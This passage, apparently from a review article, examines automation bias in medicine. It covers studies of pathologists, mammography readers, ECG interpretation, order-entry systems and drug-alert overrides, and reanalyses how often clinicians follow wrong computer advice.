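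Each expert judged 20 images alone, waited two weeks, and judged them again with the AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, they judged half of the images under a ten-second countdown. The AI system was a working model, so its errors were not planted like those in Goddard's simulator. It identified cells very accurately on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

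The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for direct DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI system, the experts changed their first answer to one that agreed with the system's. They went from wrong to right in 29 of these and from right to wrong in 38. The negative consultation rate was 7% (38 of 560).

By this measure, the system did slightly more harm than good. Yet the experts' estimates became more accurate on average: the typical distance from the true percentage fell from about 14 points to 12. Both results can be true because the first measure counts only changes that cross the threshold. Suppose that 30% of the cells in an image are tumour cells. An expert who says 27% the first time and 24% the second crosses the threshold and goes from right to wrong, though the estimate moved only three points. Another who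 goes from 90% to 40% gets much closer to the truth but counts as right both times.

The second-look problem is probably worse here than in Goddard's experiment. Her doctors had their own prescription fresh in mind and could keep it, whereas the pathologists had to produce a new number after two weeks. Some would have crossed the 25% line without the AI system's advice. Rosbach and colleagues counted only cases in which the system was also on the wrong side, which excludes some of these accidental crossings but not all. They have published the participants' answers, so others could estimate the rest. They could count how often experts moved to the wrong side when the system had agreed with their correct first answer, since the system is unlikely to have caused those changes.

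They also measured how far estimates moved towards the advice. A statistical model predicted each expert's second estimate from their first estimate and the AI system's, giving these weights of 0.55 and 0.44. Taken literally, the weights mean that an expert who first said 40% and then saw a prediction of 60% would move nearly halfway towards it. However, the system would receive some weight even if every expert ignored it, because an expert's second estimate and the system's both tend towards the true value. The experts also moved towards the system's estimate when it was further from the truth than their own, though less strongly, and this is harder to explain by that shared tendency.

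### Why similar rates can mean different things

Rosbach and colleagues noted that their 7% rate falls within Goddard's range, and took this as a sign that automation bias is fairly robust across clinical settings and study designs. The rates of negative consultations are similar, but the rates of positive consultations differ.

| Study | What clinicians used | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
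| Friedman and colleagues | Diagnostic programs | 12% | 6% |
| Westbrook and colleagues | Search system | 28% | 7% |
| McKibbon and Fridsma | Own choice of sources | 13% | 11% |
| Goddard | Simulated prescribing tool | 13% | 5% |
| Rosbach and colleagues | AI image analysis | 5% | 7% |

Participants using the search system corrected four wrong answers for every right answer they changed to a wrong one. Those using the AI system changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Judged by the last column alone, the tools would seem about equally risky.

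The last column is also the product of three quantities that vary independently. Let *r* be the share of cases in which the clinician is right at first, *w* the share of those in which the advice is wrong, and *s* the share of those in which the clinician then switches. Leaving aside changes that have nothing to do with the advice, the negative consultation rate is:

*r* × *w* × *s*

Doctors who are right 90% of the time before advice, and who get wrong advice in 10% of those cases, will switch from a right answer to a wrong one in 7% of all cases if they give in to 78% of the wrong suggestions. Doctors who are right half the time, and who get wrong advice in half of those cases, will have the same rate if they give in to only 28%. Most people would say that the first group had a serious problem with over-reliance and that the second was fairly resistant, even though their rates are the same.

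Rosbach and colleagues acknowledged that the size of the effect depends on how accurate the clinician and the system are. Their experiment is good evidence that experienced specialists can change a right answer to a wrong one after seeing a modern AI system's mistake. It does not show that they give in to wrong advice about as often as doctors did with the diagnostic programs of the 1990s. To make that comparison, researchers would have to report *s* itself, which means reporting how often the advice was wrong in cases the clinician had got right.

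## Mammography, where experiments can be set against routine use

Breast cancer screening clinics record which women they recalled for further tests and which later turned out to have cancer. Researchers can therefore compare how wrong output from computer-aided detection (CAD) software affects mammogram readers in experiments with what happened after clinics began using the software.

### How a missing mark can reassure a reader

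Most of the early studies of CAD in mammography used R2 Technology's ImageChecker. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) reports that earlier evaluations had put the ImageChecker's sensitivity at around 90%, with about two marks on every case. Screening finds roughly five cancers in every 1,000 women, so a reader who goes through 1,000 cases will see about 2,000 marks, only a handful of them on cancers. The developers could reduce the false marks by making the software less sensitive, but it would then miss more cancers.

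Readers soon learn that a mark raises the chance of cancer only slightly, and that having no marks lowers it rather more. Suppose that 10,000 women attend screening and 50 have cancer. The software puts at least one mark on the mammograms of 90% of the women with cancer and 70% of those without. Of the 7,010 women with marks, 45 have cancer, or one in 156, which is hardly more than the average of one in 200. Of the 2,990 women without marks, only five have cancer, or about one in 600. A reader who feels reassured by an unmarked mammogram is therefore right on average. The danger is that she will notice a faint shadow and dismiss it because the software did not mark it.

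How much an unmarked mammogram should reassure a radiologist also depends on how often the software raises false alarms. If it marked only 10% of healthy women, cancer would be present in about one in 1,800 unmarked cases instead of one in 600. The radiologists in *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* took the false-alarm rate into account when the software called a mammogram positive, but not when it called one negative. They would presumably find an unmarked mammogram equally reassuring at either false-alarm rate.

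In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, which covers 315 cancers and 861 normal cases, readers were more likely to recall women whose mammograms the software had marked, whether or not the women had cancer. This does not prove that the marks caused the recalls, because software and readers tend to find the same features suspicious.

### Cancers that the software missed

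Alberdi and colleagues built on a British trial by Paul Taylor and colleagues, in which 50 readers judged 180 cases, 60 of them cancers, with and without CAD. On average, CAD did not significantly change the readers' sensitivity or specificity. Alberdi's group wanted to know how often readers make mistakes on cases the software gets wrong, but the trial included only about 16 cancers that the software had missed.

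They therefore put together a new set of 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer. The software had marked the cancer in ten of the cancer cases, marked only the wrong places in 11, and marked nothing in nine. Twenty readers from Taylor's trial judged the set with CAD. They knew the software to be sensitive, and nobody told them that it had missed two-thirds of the cancers in this set.

The readers recalled 52% of the women with cancer, compared with 76% when they used CAD in Taylor's trial. Either the software had misled them or the cancers were unusually hard to see. To find out which, Alberdi and colleagues asked 19 other readers to judge the same mammograms without CAD.

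| Cases | Number | Correct decisions with CAD | Correct decisions without CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong places | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 9 | 21% | 46% |
| All cancers | 30 | 52% | 68% |
| Healthy, with marks | 12 | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, no marks | 18 | 94% | 88% |

Both explanations seem to be partly true. Even without CAD, readers found fewer than the roughly 80% of cancers usually found in practice, so the set was difficult. But readers with CAD did much worse than readers without it on the cancers that CAD had not marked. Six experienced readers later reviewed the cancers knowing where each one was, and from their comments the researchers judged that six of the cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. When these were excluded, readers with CAD found 33% of the unmarked cancers and readers without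 it found 54%.

The size of the effect is uncertain because the researchers had not planned the second study when they ran the first and could not assign readers at random. The readers with CAD recalled fewer women in every row of the table, including women whose cancers the software had marked correctly, where any effect of CAD should have been to increase recalls. These readers may have been less inclined to recall women in general. The nine-point gap on correctly marked cancers was not statistically significant, but if it reflects such a difference between the groups, about 16 of the 25 points on unmarked cancers would be due to the software.

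Results for two cancers also suggest a difference between the groups. No reader with CAD recalled either cancer, while six of the 19 readers without CAD recalled one and four recalled the other. But at least two of the experienced readers commented that these cancers were not visible even with a magnifying glass. Some of the recalls were probably lucky responses to something else in the image, as one would expect from readers who recall women more readily.

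A study reported by Patient Care found the same pattern on a smaller scale. Doctors identified 37.4% of unmarked cancers without CAD and 30.1% with it, compared with 82.7% and 83.1% of marked cancers. By the break-even formula used earlier for electrocardiograms, the software would have to mark about 95% of cancers to improve the doctors' sensitivity overall. This estimate is rough because the 0.4-point gain is too small to measure precisely. Doctors missed most of the unmarked cancers with or without CAD, which shows that the software mostly missed cancers that doctors also found hard to detect.

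Alberdi and colleagues proposed two ways a missing mark could lead a reader to miss a cancer. She might stop searching too soon because nothing has drawn her attention, or she might see the abnormality but judge it harmless because the software did not mark it. Later laboratory experiments give some support to both. *The message matters* cites experiments in which people missed more cancers when the software failed to mark them than when they had no software at all. In one experiment in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, participants were more likely to find a cancer and call it benign when the software had marked the wrong place. The same laboratory did not find this in all of its experiments.

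Readers may also fail to notice that the software is performing badly. Only ten of the 20 readers with CAD returned Alberdi's final questionnaire. Four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as in Taylor's trial, and five found the marks more useful than before because fewer were distracting.

### Weaker and stronger readers

Taylor's trial had found no average effect, but an average of zero can conceal gains for some readers and losses for others. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed its data to look for such differences. They defined the difficulty of a cancer as the share of readers who missed it without CAD. For each reader's skill, they used:

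sensitivity + specificity − 1

A reader who recalls 80% of women with cancer and 20% of healthy women has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.8 each, and so scores 0.6. A reader who recalled women at random would score zero. Without CAD, the 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76.

Povyakalo and colleagues then fitted two statistical models, one for readings with CAD and one for readings without it, to estimate the chance that a reader of a given skill would recall a cancer of a given difficulty. The difference between the two estimates is the apparent effect of CAD. Based on how this difference varied with skill and difficulty, they chose cutoffs that separated 44 less skilled readers from the six most skilled, and 45 easier cancers from 15 difficult ones.

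The 44 less skilled readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the easier cancers with CAD (95% interval 0.3 to 2.8). The six most skilled readers found 14.5 points fewer of the difficult cancers (3.4 to 25.7). Without CAD, these six had found 40% of the difficult cancers, compared with 29% for everyone else, so their loss with CAD was larger than their original advantage. The software had correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only four of the 15 difficult ones.

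The gain is larger than the loss when both are counted in decisions. An increase of 1.6 points across nearly 2,000 decisions is about 32 more correct recalls, while a loss of 14.5 points across about 90 decisions is 13 fewer. A screening programme might accept that trade-off, although it would lose some of the benefit of its best readers.

The second result needs confirmation before anyone relies on it. Povyakalo and colleagues drew the dividing lines after seeing where CAD seemed to help and hinder, so the intervals are probably too narrow. They also picked the six strongest readers by their scores without CAD. Some of these readers will have been lucky in that round and would have scored lower in another even without CAD. The researchers thought this had little influence because skill scores were only weakly related to sensitivity, but it could still explain part of a loss of 13 decisions.

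The loss is also hard to attribute to wrong marks by the software. Over-reliance should have lowered sensitivity mainly for the cancers the software missed, but when Povyakalo and colleagues grouped the cancers by whether the software had marked them correctly, they found no statistically significant effect in either group.

### Studies that found no bias

*Computed assisted detection of interval breast cancers* (Moberg, 2001) is one of the three CAD studies in which Goddard found no automation bias. An interval cancer is found between two rounds of screening, after readers judged the earlier mammogram normal. Three radiologists reviewed the earlier mammograms of 59 women with interval cancers, mixed with those of other women, first without CAD and then with it.

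The three radiologists detected 17, 12 and 11 of the cancers without CAD and 16, 10 and 13 with it, so the total went from 40 to 39. The software alone detected 14, which made it about as sensitive as the radiologists, but its specificity was only 38%. Moberg suggested the radiologists would have been more willing to change their minds if the software had raised fewer false alarms.

It is less clear whether Moberg's three radiologists ignored the absence of marks. All three had higher specificity with CAD (78%, 90% and 92%) than without it (73%, 82% and 89%). Alberdi's readers also cleared more healthy women with CAD, and readers in Taylor's trial tended to make better decisions about normal cases they had been unsure about. The absence of marks may have correctly reassured readers in many of these cases. If so, training readers to disregard missing marks would prevent some missed cancers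 but lose this benefit. Moberg's figures can only suggest this, because the study had three radiologists and the paper doesn't mention a random order of reading.

### Routine use in American clinics

Clinics did not see the same rise in specificity. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* describes the "firestorm of debate" after a team led by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, published results in 2007 from 43 screening facilities. The team had records of 429,345 mammograms taken from 222,135 women between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities introduced CAD during that time.

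| At the seven facilities | Before CAD | After CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 84,900 | 31,186 |
| Mammograms of women with cancer | 438 | 156 |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |

The fall in specificity meant that radiologists recalled about 30 more healthy women in every 1,000. Biopsies rose by almost 20%. The rise in sensitivity could easily have been due to chance, and the number of cancers found hardly changed. Ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not spread beyond the milk ducts and often grows slowly, made up 37% of those cancers, up from 28%. CAD software is good at marking the specks of calcium that tend to accompany it.

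Other researchers disagreed. AuntMinnie reports that Gromet's group found higher sensitivity for single readers with CAD and only a small increase in recalls. The randomised trial *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* concluded that one reader with CAD could be an alternative to two readers without it. This is useful for a country with too few radiologists, but the trial compared CAD with a second reader, so it does not show how CAD changes the same reader's decisions.

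The largest comparison was *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and Buist, 2015). It covered 495,818 mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it (The ASCO Post, *Study Finds No Improvement in Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography*). The readers were 271 radiologists at 66 facilities (Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute, *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening*, 2015). Sensitivity, specificity and the detection of invasive cancer did not differ with CAD, so the study did not reproduce the drop in specificity that Fenton's team had reported. Radiologists with CAD again found more ductal carcinoma in situ.

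### Why these comparisons cannot isolate over-reliance

Neither study recorded what a radiologist would have decided about the same woman without the software's marks, and the ordinary trials of decision tools had the same gap. A finding of no difference could therefore mean that radiologists ignored the software, or that it led them to find some extra cancers and miss as many others.

The extra recalls in Fenton's data are just as hard to interpret. A radiologist who recalls a healthy woman because of a false mark may have followed the software without thinking. She may equally have looked again, as the makers intended, and decided that the spot deserved another test. Facilities that buy new equipment may also change their staff, their patients or their attitude to risk at about that time. Fenton's team adjusted for the characteristics of patients and radiologists, but only those it had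 measured.

Even a serious bias would be too small to see in these averages. If the software missed one cancer in ten, it would have missed about 16 in Fenton's 156 mammograms of women with cancer after the introduction of CAD. Radiologists would have overlooked about one more of those 16 with the 7.3-point loss from the Patient Care report, and four more with Alberdi's 25-point loss. Lehman's study was much larger, but assuming five cancers per 1,000 mammograms, chance alone could still produce a difference of about three points in sensitivity between its two groups. A 25-point loss on the one cancer in ten that the software missed would lower overall sensitivity by only 2.5 points.

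### Wrong suggestions from a simulated AI

Older CAD software marked suspicious areas and left the judgement to the reader. Newer AI systems can also rate the whole examination, so a reader may have a conclusion to agree with. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, a simulated AI system suggested a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that runs from negative to highly suggestive of cancer, before the radiologists chose their own.

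Ten correct suggestions established the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results for all three levels of experience.

| Radiologists | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

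The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better, but they still chose the wrong category more than half the time. The drop also includes any help from right suggestions. Some of the errors would have made no difference to a patient, because BI-RADS has separate categories for a negative mammogram and for one with a benign finding, and a radiologist will send the woman home in either case.

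A small eye-tracking study described in the same review is closer to Alberdi's work because it tested what happens when an AI system fails to flag a cancer. Ten readers from the British screening service judged 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without it to 39% with it. The readers' eye movements changed only when the prompts were incorrect. This time the same people read the mammograms in both conditions, so differences between two groups of readers cannot explain the result. However, ten readers are too few to establish the size of the effect.

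### The MASAI trial

The best evidence on AI in actual screening comes from Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. The software gave each examination a risk score and provided the radiologists with decision support. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that one radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with the top score of 10.

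The figures below come from the analysis of cancer detection and the later follow-up of interval cancers, both of which *Augmentation or erosion?* reports.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

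In the trial, radiologists with AI support found 29% more cancers and did 44% fewer readings. Interval cancers matter more for over-reliance, since a cancer that a reader dismisses because of a low score may well cause symptoms before the next screening round. Their rate was 12% lower with AI support, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore rules out a large net increase in interval cancers but does not show that AI reduced them.

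The improvement in sensitivity is partly a result of how screening researchers calculate it, which is to divide the cancers found at screening by the total of those and the interval cancers. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, but the totals come to roughly 8.0 per 1,000 women with AI support and 6.8 without it. Radiologists with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000, while interval cancers fell by 0.2. Apart from chance, the remaining 1.2 must be cancers that would have stayed hidden until a later round or would never have caused trouble. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* interprets the additional detections as a benefit because most were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes. MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so it is still unclear whether that interpretation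 is right.

### How both results can be true

The radiologists in Dratsch's study received wrong suggestions in 30% of the test cases, far more often than a screening programme would tolerate. At that rate, the inexperienced radiologists would choose the right category in about 62% of cases overall. Following wrong suggestions just as readily would do far less damage if those suggestions were rare. If only 5% were wrong, the figure would be 77%, less than three points below the inexperienced radiologists' performance with perfect advice.

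MASAI also compared two ways of organising the work, rather than a radiologist's performance with and without advice. AI support changed the number of readers, directed their attention to the examinations with the highest scores and gave them further information while they read. These changes could raise detection even if readers trusted low scores too much.

A rough calculation shows how much over-reliance the trial could conceal. In the retrospective study of software versions, the version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87% of the cancers found at screening, so 13 of every 100 such cancers would have a lower score. If readers missed an additional 32% of these because of the score, the same drop as in the eye-tracking study, they would miss about four more cancers. Since radiologists in MASAI found 29 more cancers for every 100 found by standard reading, they could have missed those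 four and found 33 others. This is only an illustration, because nobody knows how the MASAI radiologists would have read the low-scoring mammograms without seeing the scores.

Some screening studies avoid the problem by hiding the AI result. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, in which the radiologists who first read each examination did not know what the software had found, so a low risk score could not lead them to dismiss a cancer. If the score passed a set limit, the examination went to a consensus meeting even when no radiologist had selected it.

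## What observation and incident reports from hospitals showed

In the experiments, researchers decided how often the tool would be wrong. To find out how often clinicians see wrong output at work, and what happens to patients afterwards, they had to review medical records, watch and interview staff, and read incident reports. These sources describe real patients but rarely include a comparison group, so it is harder to tell how much of the harm the computer caused.

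### Wrong diagnoses of atrial fibrillation

Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004), in *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, reinterpreted 2,298 electrocardiograms from 1,085 patients that the computer had labelled as atrial fibrillation. The computer had been wrong on 442 of them (19%), from 382 patients. The researchers then looked up these patients' records to see whether the wrong readings had affected their treatment.

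| What happened | Patients | Share of the 382 |
|---|---|---|
| The ordering physician did not correct the reading | 92 | 24% |
| The patient had unnecessary further tests | 90 | 24% |
| The final diagnosis was paroxysmal atrial fibrillation | 43 | 11% |
| The patient received inappropriate treatment, including rhythm drugs and blood thinners | 39 | 10% |

Physicians therefore caught the error in about three-quarters of the patients. When they missed it, the consequences were often serious, and 39 of the 92 patients (42%) received unnecessary treatment. The 43 wrong final diagnoses may also have been hard to undo, because paroxysmal atrial fibrillation comes and goes, and a normal electrocardiogram a month later does not rule it out.

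The study is good evidence that uncorrected computer errors led to unnecessary treatment in ordinary care. It is weaker evidence of automation bias, because Bogun and colleagues could not know what the physicians would have concluded from the same tracings without the computer's label. Some may have read the tracing carefully and made the same mistake as the computer, as many doctors did in the electrocardiogram experiments. Others may never have looked at it. The 24% would include both groups, along with any physicians who saw signs of a normal rhythm but deferred to the machine.

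The rate also varies between studies. In *Erroneous Computer Electrocardiogram Interpretation of Atrial Fibrillation and Its Clinical Consequences*, Bae, Lee and colleagues (2012) had two cardiologists reread 10,279 electrocardiograms. Physicians had left only 7.8% of the wrong readings uncorrected, and the researchers found no serious consequences. They counted cases where the computer missed atrial fibrillation as well as false diagnoses of it, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. Still, a hospital should not assume that its own physicians miss a quarter of the computer's errors.

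Bogun and colleagues started from electrocardiograms that the computer had labelled as atrial fibrillation, so they could not find patients whose atrial fibrillation it had missed. *Computer often fails to diagnose atrial fibrillation in ventricular paced rhythm*, on Dr. Smith's ECG Blog, describes one such patient, who was elderly, had a pacemaker and arrived at hospital with a massive stroke. Two earlier electrocardiograms had probably shown atrial fibrillation, which can cause strokes, but neither the computer nor the physician who checked its readings had reported it. The computer had labelled one of them "Electronic Atrial Pacer", and the physician agreed, although the tracing had none of the spikes that an atrial pacemaker produces.

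This looks like both an omission error and a commission error. But a pacemaker makes the heartbeat regular, which hides the usual sign of atrial fibrillation, so the physician might have missed it without the computer too. One case is not enough to tell. A study of false labels would not cover cases where the computer fails to report the underlying rhythm. In a series of electrocardiograms that the blog cites, this happened in 138 of 343 recordings with pacemaker activity (40%).

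### Order entry in a teaching hospital

The evidence on computerised order entry came mostly from people describing their own work. *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors* (Koppel, Metlay and colleagues, 2005) is the best-known study, and appeared in the same issue of *JAMA* as Garg's review of decision tools. Koppel and colleagues spent two years in a 750-bed American teaching hospital, where they interviewed and shadowed staff, held five focus groups and surveyed 261 doctors in training. They identified 22 ways in which the order entry system made medication errors more likely.

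Most of the problems found had little to do with excessive trust. Doctors selected the wrong patient from a list in small type, needed up to 20 screens to see all of one patient's medicines, and lost orders when the system crashed.

The clearest example of over-reliance concerned doses. The system displayed the units the pharmacy stocked, which depended on purchasing and storage. If the usual dose of a drug was 20 or 30 mg but the pharmacy stocked 10 mg tablets, the screen showed 10 mg, and some doctors ordered 10 mg because they believed it was the lowest effective dose. In the previous three months, 73% of the doctors had used the display to find a low dose of a drug they seldom prescribed, and 82% to find the range of doses. Between 10% and 14% did so every day.

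The doctors were using the computer's output in place of a drug reference, which would have exposed the mistake. This is not quite a commission error as the experiments defined it, because the computer was not giving advice. The survey does not show how many doses were wrong as a result. The stocked unit must often have matched the usual dose, which would have encouraged doctors to keep using the display this way.

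Another problem resembled an omission error. The hospital approved antibiotics for three days at a time, and on the second day staff put a reminder sticker on the patient's paper chart. Doctors mostly worked from the electronic chart, which had no reminder. In three months, 83% of the doctors had seen an unintended gap in a patient's antibiotic treatment.

Koppel and colleagues said that they had measured reported risks, not injuries to patients. Pharmacists reviewed every order and rejected about 4%, and the study made no comparison with paper orders, which also cause errors. The data do not fully support the abstract's claim that three-quarters of the doctors had observed each risk, and that the risks therefore occurred at least weekly. The researchers had survey results on only 10 of the 22 risks. Even the most common problem in their table of frequencies, difficulty in specifying medicines,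 affected only 55% of the doctors at least a few times a week. Delays in cancelling a drug affected 22% that often.

According to American Medical News (2005), supporters of order entry attacked the study for other reasons, objecting that the system dated from the late 1960s and that the researchers had studied it at a single site, which no longer used it. The government agency that funded the research also cautioned, in AHRQ's *Patient Safety/Quality*, that one hospital's experience with one product might not apply to the whole industry. Koppel and colleagues had anticipated the objection, writing that the product had held up to 60% of the market and that they had no reason to think it worse than its rivals. The objection is a good reason not to apply the study's percentages elsewhere. It matters less for the dose display, because doctors could misread a stock list on a modern screen just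 as easily.

### What "overdependence on technology" meant

Joan Ash, Emily Campbell and their colleagues in Oregon looked for similar problems at more hospitals. In 2004 and 2005 they observed staff at five hospitals for 390 hours and interviewed 32 people. They sorted the unintended consequences of order entry into nine types, one of which they called "overdependence on technology". For *The Extent and Importance of Unintended Consequences* (Ash, Sittig and colleagues, 2007), they then telephoned representatives of 176 American hospitals to ask how important eight of the nine types were.

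Of those who answered the question about dependence, 83% rated it moderately to very important. The interviewers had asked whether it would be a significant issue if the computer went down, so this figure is not strong evidence of over-reliance. An outage could severely disrupt a hospital even if its staff checked every screen against the patient's chart.

*Overdependence on Technology* (Campbell, Sittig and colleagues, 2007) described three kinds of overdependence. Hospitals without adequate backup fell into disorder when the system failed, users had false expectations about the accuracy of data and how the system processed it, and some clinicians could no longer work efficiently without a computer. Only the false expectations are close to automation bias.

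The comments volunteered in the telephone survey are more informative than the ratings. According to one, staff expect the computer to catch any errors and so "don't examine things as closely". According to another, someone "gets numb looking at alert messages and skips by an important one". Users of the same kind of system therefore described both over-reliance and under-reliance.

Such comments cannot be used to calculate a rate. The response rate was 47%, and most of the people interviewed were information technology staff with a clinical background. Ash and colleagues suspected that these staff might be too favourable to the systems, which could be why only 47% of respondents rated new kinds of errors as moderately to very important.

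### Dilantin and diltiazem

Incident reports can show how an error passed from one person to the next. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), in *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* (2016), analysed a case that has since become a standard example. Patient Safety Solutions, in *ISMP's Grissinger on Overreliance on Technology* (2019), traces the case to a bulletin from ISMP's Canadian counterpart and gives more detail about the pharmacy.

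A doctor admitted a patient with new seizures and handwrote an order for 300 mg of Dilantin, a brand of the anti-seizure drug phenytoin. A pharmacy staff member who was fairly new to that clinical area typed "DIL" into the computer and was interrupted. When they returned to the task, they entered an order for 300 mg of diltiazem, a heart drug that lowers blood pressure and slows the pulse.

Meanwhile, a nurse on the ward copied "Dilantin" correctly onto the patient's medication record, a computer-printed sheet with handwritten additions. A nurse checked the entry against the doctor's order and signed it. That evening another nurse went to the automated dispensing cabinet, a locked cupboard with a screen that lists each patient's medicines. The nurse noticed that the screen did not match the medication record, but accepted the screen as correct and gave the patient diltiazem. Staff discovered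 the error the next morning, when the patient had very low blood pressure and a slow heartbeat.

ISMP attributes two errors to automation bias, one in the pharmacy and one at the cabinet. The evening nurse's error fits the definition well because the correct drug was on the sheet, the nurse saw the conflict, and checking the original order could have resolved it. Jovchevski and colleagues would call this strong automation bias.

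The pharmacy error is a more doubtful example of automation bias, because the computer did not recommend diltiazem for seizures. In *ISMP Canada* (2016), Patient Safety Solutions compares the mistake to clicking on the wrong line of a drop-down list, which happens with any software. The staff member may then have relied too much on the computer, assuming that the name on the screen was the intended one and not rereading the handwritten order.

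Another possible explanation is that the nurse at the cabinet assumed a pharmacist had changed the order for a good reason, since the screen displayed what someone in the pharmacy had entered. If so, the nurse trusted a colleague as much as a machine. ISMP points out that people tend to forget that such displays depend on human entries.

Patient Safety Solutions describes a second incident, in which an insulin overdose reached the patient despite more electronic checks. A doctor who seldom ordered insulin mistook "U-100" in a patient's records, the strength of the preparation, for a dose of 100 units. The order entry system accepted the order. The pharmacy software had no upper limit for insulin, so it did not prompt the pharmacist to look again. A nurse found the dose surprisingly large, but she scanned the barcodes on the drug and the patient's wristband, which matched the order, and gave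 the injection. Still uneasy, she went back to the records and found that the patient normally took 10 units. She checked his blood sugar and gave him glucose in time to prevent serious harm.

The barcodes could confirm that the nurse had the drug and patient named in the order, but not that the order made sense. A participant in the interview study *What are the unintended patient safety consequences of healthcare technologies* recalled a nurse saying, "somebody must have checked it or the system would tell me".

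Incident reports show how trusting a screen can let an error reach the patient, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens. Staff report an error only if they notice it, and they have little reason to report the many occasions when a dispensing cabinet was right and a handwritten sheet was wrong. Analysts also know the outcome when they review a report, which makes misplaced trust easy to see. In *Computerized prescriber order entry-related patient safety reports*, researchers could assign a cause in only 403 (31%) of the cases they examined, partly because the quality of the reports varied.

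### Warnings that clinicians dismiss

Clinicians in the same period also ignored many computer warnings. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs and colleagues, 2006) reviewed the published studies and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety warnings. Later, *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) reported that prescribers overrode about 53% of warnings.

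An override can be the right decision. Nanji's group reviewed a sample of overrides and judged just over half of them appropriate. A doctor may know that the patient has taken two interacting drugs together for years without trouble, or that the "allergy" on record was an upset stomach. An override rate therefore counts well-judged decisions as well as cases of under-reliance.

False alarms lead doctors to neglect warnings. Suppose doctors enter 1,000 orders, 20 of them dangerous. The system flags 18 of the dangerous orders but also 98 of the 980 safe ones, so only 18 of its 116 warnings (16%) are justified. A doctor who reads every warning and judges it correctly will override 98 of them (84%) and stop all 18 dangerous orders that were flagged. Another doctor, tired of reading mostly false alarms, dismisses 84% of the warnings without looking. This doctor has the same override rate but will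 stop only about three of those 18 orders.

Doctors can easily get into the habit of not reading warnings, because each one takes time to read and five times out of six that time is wasted. True and false warnings usually look alike until they are read, so a doctor who skips them will miss some true ones. *Some unintended consequences of clinical decision support systems* (2007), which reports a qualitative study with 47 examples, lists inappropriate content and the difficulty of keeping content current among the problems with decision support. Both would add to the false alarms.

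The same example explains why over-reliance can develop alongside under-reliance. The system gives no warning for 884 of the orders, and only two of these are dangerous. A doctor who assumes that an order without a warning is safe will be right 99.8% of the time. Doctors who use the system can therefore learn to make that assumption even as they learn to dismiss its warnings. The assumption becomes dangerous when the system has no rule that covers the order, as with the insulin dose.

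Under-reliance and over-reliance can also occur in different people handling the same order. At the hospital in Koppel's study, the system displayed allergy warnings only after a doctor had placed the order. Some doctors ignored the warnings because they were scrolling quickly, had many drugs to order, or thought the allergy information might be false. They said the late warnings encouraged them to leave allergy checks to the pharmacists. If the doctor ignores the warning and the pharmacist relies on software to flag unsafe orders, nobody checks for allergies.

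A simpler problem with diagnostic programs was that doctors often did not use them. *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) reported a blinded test with ten meningitis cases, in which specialists rated the advice of MYCIN, a Stanford program, at least as highly as that of the university's own infectious disease experts. MYCIN never entered routine use. Nurses at Westminster Hospital had a program designed for their ward, ACORN, but their records showed clear use of it for fewer than a quarter of eligible patients.

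Even doctors who helped to introduce the technology had doubts about it. *The story behind the story* (McAlearney, Chisolm and colleagues, 2007) reports on ten focus groups with 71 physicians involved in such projects across the United States, and its subtitle refers to "physician skepticism". Incident reports rarely record neglect of these tools, because when a doctor misses a diagnosis without opening the program, usually nobody finds out that the program would have suggested it.

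### Performance after the tool is gone

Campbell's finding that some clinicians could not work efficiently without a computer raises the separate concern that people who regularly use a tool may become worse at the task itself. In the interview study *Building a house without foundations*, intensive care nurses said they used to calculate noradrenaline doses every hour but had forgotten how to do it quickly since a computer began doing it.

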